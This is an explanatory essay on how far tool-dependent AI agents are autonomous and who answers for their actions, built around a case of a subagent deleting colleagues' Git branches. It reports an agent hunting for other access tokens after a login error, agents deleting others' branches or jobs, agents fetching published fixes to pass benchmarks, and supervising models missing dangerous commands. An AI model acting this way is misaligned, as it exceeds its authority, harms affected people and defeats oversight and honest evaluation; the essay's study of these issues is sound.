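# Autonomy and Accountability of AI Agents That Depend on Tools, Supervisors or Subagents

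## What is an AI agent made of, and what does it depend on?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, in which a language model chooses each action and ordinary programs carry it out. While a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on, an agent can search files, run commands, submit forms or change a customer's booking, then use the result to choose its next action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes two common uses in industry as of mid-2026. Some agents help staff with coding, research and scheduling. Others process documents or answer customers' questions, under much stricter limits.

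An AI agent acts through tools that other people built, often needs a second model's approval before it may act, and may pass parts of its job to other agents. Vendors present agents as systems that work on their own, but these dependencies make it hard to say how independent an agent is and who must answer when it does harm.

### The parts and the loop

The language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open or delete a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. It runs the agent's working loop, gives the model a list of tools, holds passwords and keys, and returns results. The AI company Anthropic explains the division in the glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop, and call the added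 tools and memory modules the "scaffold". Anthropic uses "harness" for both. This wider sense is more useful for questions of control, since the same software usually offers a tool and controls whether a call to it goes through.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes its final message. A single user instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls.

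The model proposes actions and the harness executes them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) conclude in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that what an agent can do never depends on the model alone. Even if the model writes an excellent plan, the harness may give it credentials that are far too broad, or the request for the user's confirmation may arrive after the irreversible step. Words like "plan" and "choose" are shorthand. Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without implying understanding, intent or moral agency.

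A tool is a program or service that the model can call to read or change something outside itself. The most powerful tool is usually the shell, a text interface for running commands, because it gives the model access to nearly everything else on the machine. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command its user could run. Other tools come from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to services such as Slack or a company database. The harness has less control over these tools. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

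An agent's memory consists mostly of what the harness puts back into the prompt. Codex resends the conversation with every query, but the context window limits how much text a model can handle at once. When a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost, so a user who began with "leave the release branches alone" cannot count on that instruction still being in the prompt three hours later. Claude Code also keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, when a new session starts.

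Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that outside services accept as proof of identity. An agent that runs in a programmer's terminal can generally use any service the programmer is logged in to, and the service may be unable to tell the two apart. Other credentials left on a machine can also give an agent far more access than its user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

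### An example: the deleted branches

A small accident with shared code shows how these parts work together. Programmers keep code in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores each successive version of a project. A branch is a separate line of work in the project. A team may have dozens, some finished and forgotten, others in daily use. Local branches are stored on a programmer's own machine, and remote branches are stored on a server the whole team shares.

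A user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent is an orchestrator, meaning it splits up work and assigns the parts to other agents, and it gives this job to a subagent. The subagent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the names of those that look old, and proposes a command to delete every match. A supervising model, which reviews actions and can block dangerous ones, allows the command. Git deletes the branches from the server, including several that colleagues were using. The subagent reports that it has removed the old branches, and the orchestrator tells the user that the job is done.

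The example adapts a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, in which an agent given the same instruction listed remote branches, built a pattern match and issued a delete. The subagent, the missed check and the colleagues' use of the branches are additions. Anthropic says its supervising model would block the original action because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. A miss is still realistic, since the company's own tests show that the supervising model fails to block some similar actions.

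The branch deletion can be explained without malice. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, it follows hostile instructions someone planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic attributes the deletion to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend. An honest mistake about whose branches they were would have produced the same command.

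Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that these copies cannot cover actions on remote systems. If an agent deletes a remote branch, a colleague with a recent local copy could restore it, but otherwise the work may be lost.

### Dependence on tools, on a supervising model and on subagents

The agent in the example knows the branches only through what Git returns. If the subagent requests a list of names and dates, the model can't tell that someone is still working on one of the branches unless it calls another tool. In a second case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In both cases, the tools worked as designed, and the model guessed at the information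 they hadn't returned. Dependence on tools is the most basic kind, because it concerns everything the agent can perceive or do. Without tools there is no agent, because Claude can then only respond with text, according to Anthropic's glossary.

The agent depends on a supervising model for permission to act, but the supervising model adds nothing to those abilities. In Claude Code, the supervising model's review replaces the user's own approval of individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several subscription plans would start with this review switched on. If the user switches it off, the agent is just as capable, and either a person goes back to approving commands or nobody does. The user also comes to depend on the supervising model, having stopped reading the commands. In the branch example, the supervising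 model's approval was the last check before the deletion, and the user never saw the command.

An orchestrator depends on subagents for work it does not see. A subagent is an agent with its own loop and tools. In Claude Code, it normally starts without the earlier conversation. The orchestrator sends it a written assignment and gets back a final message. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool calls and results in between stay inside the subagent. This keeps a long search through dozens of files from filling the orchestrator's context window, but it also means that both agents lack context. Suppose the assignment reads "delete old branches from the repository". The subagent has no record that the user only said "clean up", or that the user had spent the morning on local branches. It cannot check with the user, because Anthropic specifies that ordinary subagents do not have the tool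 for asking the user questions. The orchestrator then receives a sentence about old branches, without a list of the ones deleted.

An orchestrator could often do the work itself, so its dependence on subagents is more a matter of choice than the other kinds of dependence. The user usually doesn't make this choice. Claude decides when to start subagents and how many, and subagents can start their own, so one request can grow into what Anthropic calls a tree of agents. A delegation chain is the sequence of assignments from the first person to the component that finally acts, and the kinds of dependence accumulate along it. Each subagent has its own tools, and a supervising model may have to judge a command without the conversation that led to it.

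Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegating involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a task, which raises the question of accountability for the outcome. They call for stricter safeguards on actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database. By their standard, the assignment in the branch example is incomplete because it specifies the work but not how much the subagent may decide alone.

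### Authority, control, responsibility, accountability and liability

Everyday speech runs these five words together, but they have different answers in the branch example.

An agent's authority is what it has permission to do from someone entitled to give that permission, and it may be much less than what the agent is able to do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines authority by the grants that run from one party to the next, independently of the agent's own policy, so an agent can follow every rule in its own software and still exceed its authority. The user's login allowed the agent to delete any branch on the server, but it is doubtful that "clean up old branches" permitted it to delete other people's work, and the user may have had no right to permit that.

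Control is a principal's ability to direct, correct or stop an agent in time to make a difference. The principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose behalf the agent acts. A Claude Code user can halt the agent at any moment by pressing a key, but this was little help to someone who didn't know a deletion was coming.

Responsibility is the least precise of the five terms. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the OECD's AI principles, notes that the word can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome and can also carry moral expectations. The subagent's command plainly helped to cause the loss, but that does not establish whether anyone deserves blame for it.

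Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Shi and DiFranzo stress that accountability needs an audience with the power to question, judge and require correction, and that a log is at most evidence for that audience. Even with a complete record of the deletion on the user's machine, the colleagues whose work was deleted could get no notice and have nowhere to complain.

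Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty for it. An employer might have to explain an accident to its staff and change its procedures without owing anyone money. The law also sometimes makes a company pay for harm that nobody would call its fault.

### The two claims

People who sell, buy and regulate agents rely on the claim that agents act independently. Shi and DiFranzo say agents are sold with the promise that they keep acting when the user stops watching. Anthropic advertises automatic review as a way to let Claude work autonomously for longer, but in the same announcement it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A system can run for hours without its user and still rely on other components at every step, so whether it counts as autonomous depends on what "autonomy" means.

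The other claim is that it stays clear who is responsible for what agents do. The OECD holds that the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for their proper functioning, each according to its role. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, including its actions and guardrails. Both positions describe what should happen, and practice may fall short of them. In the branch example, the responsible party could be the user who typed the request, the employer that gave the agent access to a shared server, or the company that supplied the model, the harness and the supervising model. The sequence of events alone does not show which of them is responsible.

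## Can an agent that depends on others be autonomous?

The agent that deleted the branches was autonomous by some current definitions and not by others, partly because disciplines use the word differently. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy* (2020), a short guide from its law school, traces the word to the Greek for "self" and "law". In philosophy, an autonomous being makes its own rules of conduct and follows them. Engineers require much less, calling a system autonomous if it can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator.

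### Acting without the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, develop the engineering sense. An agent's autonomy, for them, is the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. The branch cleanup would go differently at each:

- Level 1, the user as operator: the user plans the cleanup and picks the branches, and the agent helps on request, for instance by writing a delete command.
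- Level 2, the user as collaborator: user and agent draft the plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Level 3, the user as consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work but asks for advice along the way, such as which branches colleagues still need.
- Level 4, the user as approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on a consequential step such as the deletion.
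- Level 5, the user as observer: the agent decides everything, and the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change its course.

The levels describe an agent's design, so one run may not be enough to identify its level. In the accident, the user did nothing between the request and the report, which is consistent with level 5 but doesn't establish it. An agent that would stop to ask for a missing password is a level 4 agent, even in a run where no password is missing.

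Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is, but the test they propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and the agent counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass rate. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. A weak agent that its developer built to run alone would fail the unaided round and miss level 5.

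Other scales combine capability with independence from oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, adopts Feng and colleagues' definition but also includes a scale that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do all tasks without oversight or control. According to the compendium, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. On Feng and colleagues' scale, however, a developer could build one today by giving the user no way to intervene, even if the agent worked badly.

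### An agenda of its own

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a definition meant to separate software agents from ordinary programs. It defines an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense later. The subagent in the example easily fits most of this definition. It sensed its environment by listing the branches and acted on it by deleting some, which would have shortened a second listing.

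Whether the subagent had its own agenda depends on what "own" means. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, the ability to choose actions by one's own judgment under goals someone else has set, from strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and values. The subagent had its own agenda if the agenda only needed to guide its choices, but not if the subagent also had to originate it, because the goal came from the user through the orchestrator.

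*Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post on the work of Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, supports a position between these readings. It describes an autonomous agent as one that can generate new goals as means to the goals it already has. The subagent did something like this when it set out to find names that looked old and write a pattern that matched them, though nobody had asked for a pattern. Weak autonomy was enough to cause the damage because the subagent's mistake was its choice of means.

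### No principal with authority over it

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classifies an agent as delegated if anyone holds a mandate over it and as autonomous otherwise, with no degrees of autonomy. A mandate is an authorization to act on a party's behalf that the party can revoke. The user's involvement and the origin of the agent's goals do not affect the classification. Under this definition, a self-driving car is delegated because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if the car needs no help on the road. The paper's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself.

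The subagent and the orchestrator were therefore both delegated agents. Deleting the colleagues' work may have gone beyond what the user authorized, but an agent remains delegated when it exceeds its mandate. Ownership does not determine whether an agent is autonomous either. A company could own an autonomous agent and keep the power to shut it down without having any authority over what it does for anyone. If a user gave an agent a goal and gave up the right to withdraw it, the agent would become autonomous, even though the goal came from the user.

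By this test, hardly any agent on sale is autonomous, since customers buy agents to act for them. The test is useful for accountability because it directs attention to whoever granted the authority. But it is a poor guide to control, because a user who sleeps while an agent works through the night still holds the mandate without controlling what the agent does.

### Setting one's own ends

Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" for the capacity of a rational being to give itself the law on which it acts. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) judge current systems by a modern idea of autonomy descended from Kant's. On their view, fully autonomous agents act on values that are genuinely their own and have the skills and self-respect needed to examine those values. They must be able to set and reorder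 their own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and revise the principles that guide them. The requirement about options comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a man stuck in a pit, free to drink a drop of water now or later but with options too limited for him to direct his own life.

Formosa and colleagues place current AI near the bottom of a spectrum that starts with "basic machine autonomy", the ability to follow a complex algorithm without real-time human input. They compare AI systems to people shaped by oppressive socialization, because training imposes values on them that they cannot critically revise. The subagent fits this description because it wrote its pattern to keep the repository tidy but never had the authority to decide whether tidiness was worth pursuing.

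They also deny that current systems have even the basic agency of a bacterium, partly because they think language models only react and cannot adapt to new circumstances. That is now hard to reconcile with an agent that gets a login error and looks for another way in. But their argument about full autonomy does not depend on this claim, because an agent may be very resourceful in pursuing its goals even when its developer and user set those goals.

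### Autonomous from whom, and for what?

Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, started from dependence. In *Foundations for interaction*, Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) claimed that any account of how intelligent agents interact needs a theory of how they depend on one another. Castelfranchi (1995) then argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is itself a relation. He distinguished executive autonomy, roughly the freedom to choose the means, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. The programme gave a 2000 paper its title, *Founding Agents Autonomy on Dependence Theory*.

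The fuller statement is by Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*. An agent is autonomous from its environment or from another agent with respect to a resource it needs and a goal it is to achieve. Otherwise it is dependent on them. So "is autonomous" has four places to fill: agent *x* is autonomous from *y*, for resource *r* and goal *g*, when *x* can achieve *g* without *y* providing *r*. The resource may be a thing, such as a file, or it may be something only another agent can do. For the goal of deleting the branches, the subagent's relations were mixed:

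| In relation to | For | The subagent was |
|---|---|---|
| Git | listing and deleting branches | dependent |
| the orchestrator | the assignment | dependent |
| the supervising model | clearance to run the command | dependent |
| the user | the login | dependent |
| the user | approval of the command | autonomous |
| the colleagues | consent to the loss of their work | autonomous |

The subagent depended on nearly everything around it, yet it could delete the branches without the consent of the people who could lose their work. A single rating, such as "70% autonomous" or a level on a scale, would hide that.

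Castelfranchi and Falcone also hold that belonging to a group or organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can increase it too, by providing powers and resources. An orchestrator with twenty subagents depends on more than one working alone does, but it can get further without going back to its user.

Whether an agent is autonomous also depends on where one draws its boundary. *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation* (2004), which builds on Castelfranchi's work, points out that what looks like a single agent from outside may consist of many subagents. If the orchestrator, the subagent and the supervising model count as one agent, the subagent's dependences on the other two are internal to that agent. The combined agent still depends on Git and the user's login.

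### The argument from dependence

A short argument seems to show that no AI agent is autonomous:

1. Every AI agent needs tools, and often a supervising model or subagents too, to reach its goals.
2. A system that needs something from another to reach its goals depends on that other.
3. A system that depends on another is not autonomous.
4. So no AI agent is autonomous.

The premise about tools is true, since a language model without them can only return text. The next premise just defines dependence. The remaining premise, that whatever depends on another is not autonomous, has two readings. It may mean that the system is not autonomous *from that other, for that resource*. This is true by definition in Castelfranchi's terms, but then the argument yields only a list of particular dependences like the one in the table. It may instead mean that the system is not autonomous in any respect.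 This reading gives the sweeping conclusion, but it needs separate support.

If dependence ruled out autonomy, people would not be autonomous either, because they depend on others constantly. A surgeon needs instruments and an anaesthetist, and learned both the trade and a sense of right and wrong from other people, yet few would conclude that the surgeon makes no decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a long-standing criticism that the ideal of autonomy overlooks dependence and social relationships, and reports that most philosophers of autonomy have answered that such ties are compatible with deciding one's own course. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) makes a similar point about upbringing. If free will required control over everything that had shaped a person's character, nobody would have it, and no judge could hold anyone responsible for a crime.

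The argument conflates self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, with self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the two. Needing tools mainly affects self-sufficiency. An agent that needs Git to delete a branch may still choose which branch to delete. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) accordingly allows an autonomous agent any amount of external input, as long as the agent remains the main place where decisions are made. It excludes many trading programs on financial exchanges because they rigidly carry out strategies that their firms wrote in advance, so the decisions belong to the firms.

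I would be a mistake, though, to take the comparison with people as evidence that AI agents are autonomous.

The comparison with a surgeon shows only that dependence alone does not rule out autonomy. It is strongest for instruments, because whoever uses a scalpel or a shell command still decides what to do with it. Colleagues are a harder case, because an anaesthetist who can halt an operation limits the surgeon's freedom, much as a supervising model limits an agent's. The comparison is weakest for upbringing. Parents lose the power to reset their children's values, while a developer can retrain a model, and the harness can give it new instructions at every step.

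### Who can override the standard of success?

Hood (2025), in *The Autonomy Threshold*, argues that that kind of lasting outside power rules out autonomy. Under Hood's "Autonomy Threshold Theorem", a system is autonomous if and only if its terminal evaluation function arises within the system and no outside party retains the authority to override it. This function is the final standard by which the system's results count as success or failure. Hood argues that every deployed system fails this test because each relies on training objectives, reward signals or human oversight that others impose.

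*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the factual part of this, arguing that language models learn by imitating patterns in human data and cannot evaluate their own outputs without external signals. In the branch example, the subagent reported success because the branches were gone. After hearing from angry colleagues, the user could declare the same result a failure, and the agent would have no standing to disagree.

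Hood's condition separates machines from people much better than the argument from dependence does, and Hood considers the objection that evolution set human standards too. The requirement that nobody can override the standard naturally answers this objection, since evolution cannot step in and correct an adult who decides not to have children. The requirement that the standard arise within the system is harder to defend. If it rules out outside shaping, people fail it along with machines. If it allows shaping by genes and parents, there must be some further reason to rule out shaping by training.

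Even the ban on overriding is open to dispute. Suppose someone has the authority to rewrite a person's values but never uses it. The person could be considered autonomous as long as the authority goes unused, or living at another's mercy could already count as a loss of autonomy. Hood's theorem assumes the second answer. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* counts the program that plays against itself as autonomous because no principal directs its moves, but by Hood's standard it is not autonomous, because its designers chose what counts as winning.

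Hood concludes that "levels of autonomy" are incoherent because a system either has the final say over its standard of success or does not. But Hood also accepts that operational independence comes in degrees. Feng and colleagues grade operational independence, so the objection does not apply to their levels, though calling them levels of autonomy may be misleading.

### The calculator agent

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs continuously in the background of an application, processing large volumes of calculations without supervision. It has low agency because it can do so little, but high autonomy because no user is involved. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

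This result is strange if autonomy means self-direction. The calculator agent has hardly anything to decide, and even Raz's man in the pit has more options. The agent would probably not count as autonomous under the test in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* either, if it merely carries out a fixed routine. Feng and colleagues' definition measures how absent the user is without measuring how much that absence leaves for the agent to decide.

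Someone assessing risk therefore has to consider the two together. A lack of supervision is riskier in an agent that can delete a week's work through a shell and a team login than in a calculator that can return a wrong sum. Feng and colleagues' proposal for certifying agents takes both into account. An outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool that could, for example, change a database.

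### The subagent that no human watches

Suppose instead that the orchestrator in the branch example directs its subagent closely. It asks the subagent for a list of branches, chooses which ones to delete, and dictates each command. The person who typed the request is at lunch, so no human is involved in anything the subagent does, but the subagent still decides almost nothing.

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request for an agent's services, which may be another AI, so their levels can describe this arrangement. The orchestrator is the subagent's user and acts as an operator, so the subagent works at level 1. The person is the orchestrator's user, and the orchestrator may be working at level 4 or 5. The subagent is autonomous from people, because no person has to approve or guide its steps, but not from its orchestrator. In the accident as first described,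 the orchestrator sent one vague sentence and waited, which left the subagent far more freedom from both people and the orchestrator.

Reid and colleagues define autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. By this definition, the closely directed subagent is as autonomous as the one left to itself, because the definition covers only intervention by humans.

Feng and colleagues' definition also has a gap, because it leaves out oversight by other models. A supervising model does not request the agent's services, so it is not a user, and its vetoes do not count as user involvement. If a developer replaces the user's approval of each command with a model's approval, the agent's autonomy level goes up even though the model still checks every command. Anyone assessing how freely the agent acts has to consider the supervising model separately.

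### What developers usually mean

Developers who call an agent autonomous usually mean that it works without a person stepping in. Anthropic uses the word this way when it advertises automatic review. Similarly, in Reid and colleagues' glossary, a highly autonomous agent decides and executes on its own, while one with little autonomy often pauses for approval. A system can be autonomous in this sense even if it depends on tools, supervising models and subagents throughout, and one can check this by measuring how long it runs between human interventions.

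This sense of "autonomous" does not specify whether the agent had permission for what it did, or whether the absent person could have returned in time to stop it. The agent that deleted the branches could accurately be called autonomous in this sense, even though its user held the mandate and its developer shaped what it treated as good work. The colleagues would still not know who owed them an explanation.

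## How independently do deployed agents work?

Developers often advertise how long their agents can work independently. Anthropic promised that automatic review would let Claude "work autonomously for longer stretches" and make it more practical to leave newer models running for hours. OpenAI wrote in *How agents are transforming work* (2026) that agents "can operate independently for minutes or hours". In September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Usage data published by both companies give a more mixed picture.

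### Time between interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines two kinds of data. Anthropic can follow sessions in Claude Code, its own product, from start to finish. It sees agents that other companies build on its models only one tool call at a time, so the researchers randomly sampled 998,481 calls. Because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, they had Claude classify them.

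The study timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median understates how much work happens in long turns, since one 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median ones.

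Turn length rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its own staff's sessions offer some support. Between August and December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The smooth rise suggests that something besides new models lengthened the turns, but it doesn't show that the other 999 turns in a thousand would have gone well if they had run longer.

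As users gain experience, they more often let Claude run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, but acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The timings can't settle this, because an uninterrupted turn looks the same whether the user was watching closely or not watching at all.

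On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches. How long a run lasts therefore depends partly on how readily the developer has trained the model to ask questions.

Among the sampled tool calls from other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex work (67%) than on the simplest (87%). The figures for human involvement are probably too high because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, but a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The researchers could not tell real actions from tests. All the data come from one provider, and about half the tool calls were in software engineering.

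Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed practically anything. For example, a rule that permits every Python program also permits one that deletes files. The 25% is not directly comparable with the February figures, which measure auto-approval by experience rather than the mode a session starts in.

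### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

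This division doesn't guarantee that people make the decisions that matter most. In the branch example, the user decided on a cleanup, but choosing which branches to delete counted as execution.

Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It typically took about five for novices and twelve for people with expert knowledge of the task, so it did the most between prompts for the people best able to direct it. The study excludes non-interactive sessions, where a person is least likely to be present. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity.

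People also start most of the work, at least on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *AgentLogs* (2026) records what triggered sessions of the site's cloud agents. People started 29.5% of sessions by mentioning the agent in comments on proposed code changes, about 19% by typing a prompt, and 18% by assigning it an issue. Failed automated workflows and security or quality alerts triggered only 2.2%. Another 10.8% came through programming interfaces, chat or connected services such as Slack, and some of those may have started without a person's involvement.

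People steer OpenAI's "automated" research intern, although its name suggests that it works alone. OpenAI reported that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The company's definition of a research intern also includes working "under human direction".

A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

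### What the harness contributes

The work that usage reports credit to Claude or Codex is only partly due to the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. A benchmark scores the whole sequence of steps that the pair produces. Differences between scores can come from the model, the harness, how well the two suit each other, or chance variation between runs. Shi and DiFranzo call capability "mediated" when a model and its harness produce it together.

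Researchers measure the effect of the harness, the software around a model, by changing it while keeping the model fixed. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness on 169 coding tasks, with a small context window and eight minutes per attempt. The ordinary version passed the full conversation to the model and solved 43 tasks. The other version solved 72. It shortened old tool results as the window filled up and responded when the work stalled or began to repeat itself. The small window favoured the second version because managing context matters most when space is short.

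Complete harnesses can differ by similar amounts. The table below shows results for single models from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026); *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows across languages; and *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 everyday tasks.

| Source | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (standardized harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
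| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% (Codex) | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| Koc and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 65.3% (Pi) |

All three OpenAI models that Koc and colleagues tested did worst in Claude Code, a competitor's harness. Changing the harness hardly affects some other models. In *PolyWorkBench*, GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one percentage point across harnesses.

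The harness makes a much smaller difference when scores are averaged over many models. Koc and colleagues ran twelve models in five harnesses. The models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, but the harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the harness that scored highest, though it led by only a hundredth of a point.

Some published differences between harnesses may be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same model in the same harness. A few larger gaps remained, but which harness did better depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led one of them by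 14 points with a DeepSeek model, so a developer can't assume that a harness that helps one model will help another.

In the same experiment, the mini-SWE-agent harness gave the model only a shell, while Claude Code added special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Averaged over four models and more than 400 tasks, their scores differed by 0.2 points. This suggests that the extra tools add little to an agent's score on such tasks, because it can do the same things with shell commands.

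The harness still matters, even though the average differences are small. All the products in these comparisons can already read files, run commands and return results. A poor connection between harness and task can lower scores sharply. In an earlier study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one.

### Long runs, high scores and independence

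Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iOS app. The run lasted 14.6 hours, but the model was working for 26% of that time, or a little under four hours. The rest went to tests, builds, other tool calls and idle waiting. The coding agents did not need a person to approve each step, but they depended on a manager agent to approve each plan and two other agents to review each change.

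Long runs can also be a sign of trouble. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run by the same model in the same harness. Total hours of agent work do not show how long any one agent ran without a person. OpenAI reported that by June 2026 its heaviest internal users, at the 99th percentile, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires at least three agents running at once.

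Benchmark results often come in hours too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that this figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs, and that METR's tests involve no human interaction or real-world consequences.

A high score may not show that the agent did the intended work. When Liu and Han first gave their agents web access, 71% of the runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. A low score can also be misleading. In one task by Koc and colleagues, agents had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files that supported the choice. They picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because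 they left out a required file name.

Benchmarks also leave out much of the work people do for deployed agents, because someone has written a clear task, prepared the files and decided what counts as success before the test begins. An agent that needs no help under those conditions may still need a lot when a user makes a vague request such as "clean up old branches".

When the agent deleted the branches, it acted without the user at the one step where involving the user could have prevented the damage. Neither run length nor a benchmark score would have revealed this. The turn could have been short, and a benchmark that checked only whether the old branches were gone would have counted it as a success.

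### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public information as of the end of 2025. It rates them on the five levels of autonomy, which are based on the user's role. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Business agents often reached levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up and events such as a new email could start them.

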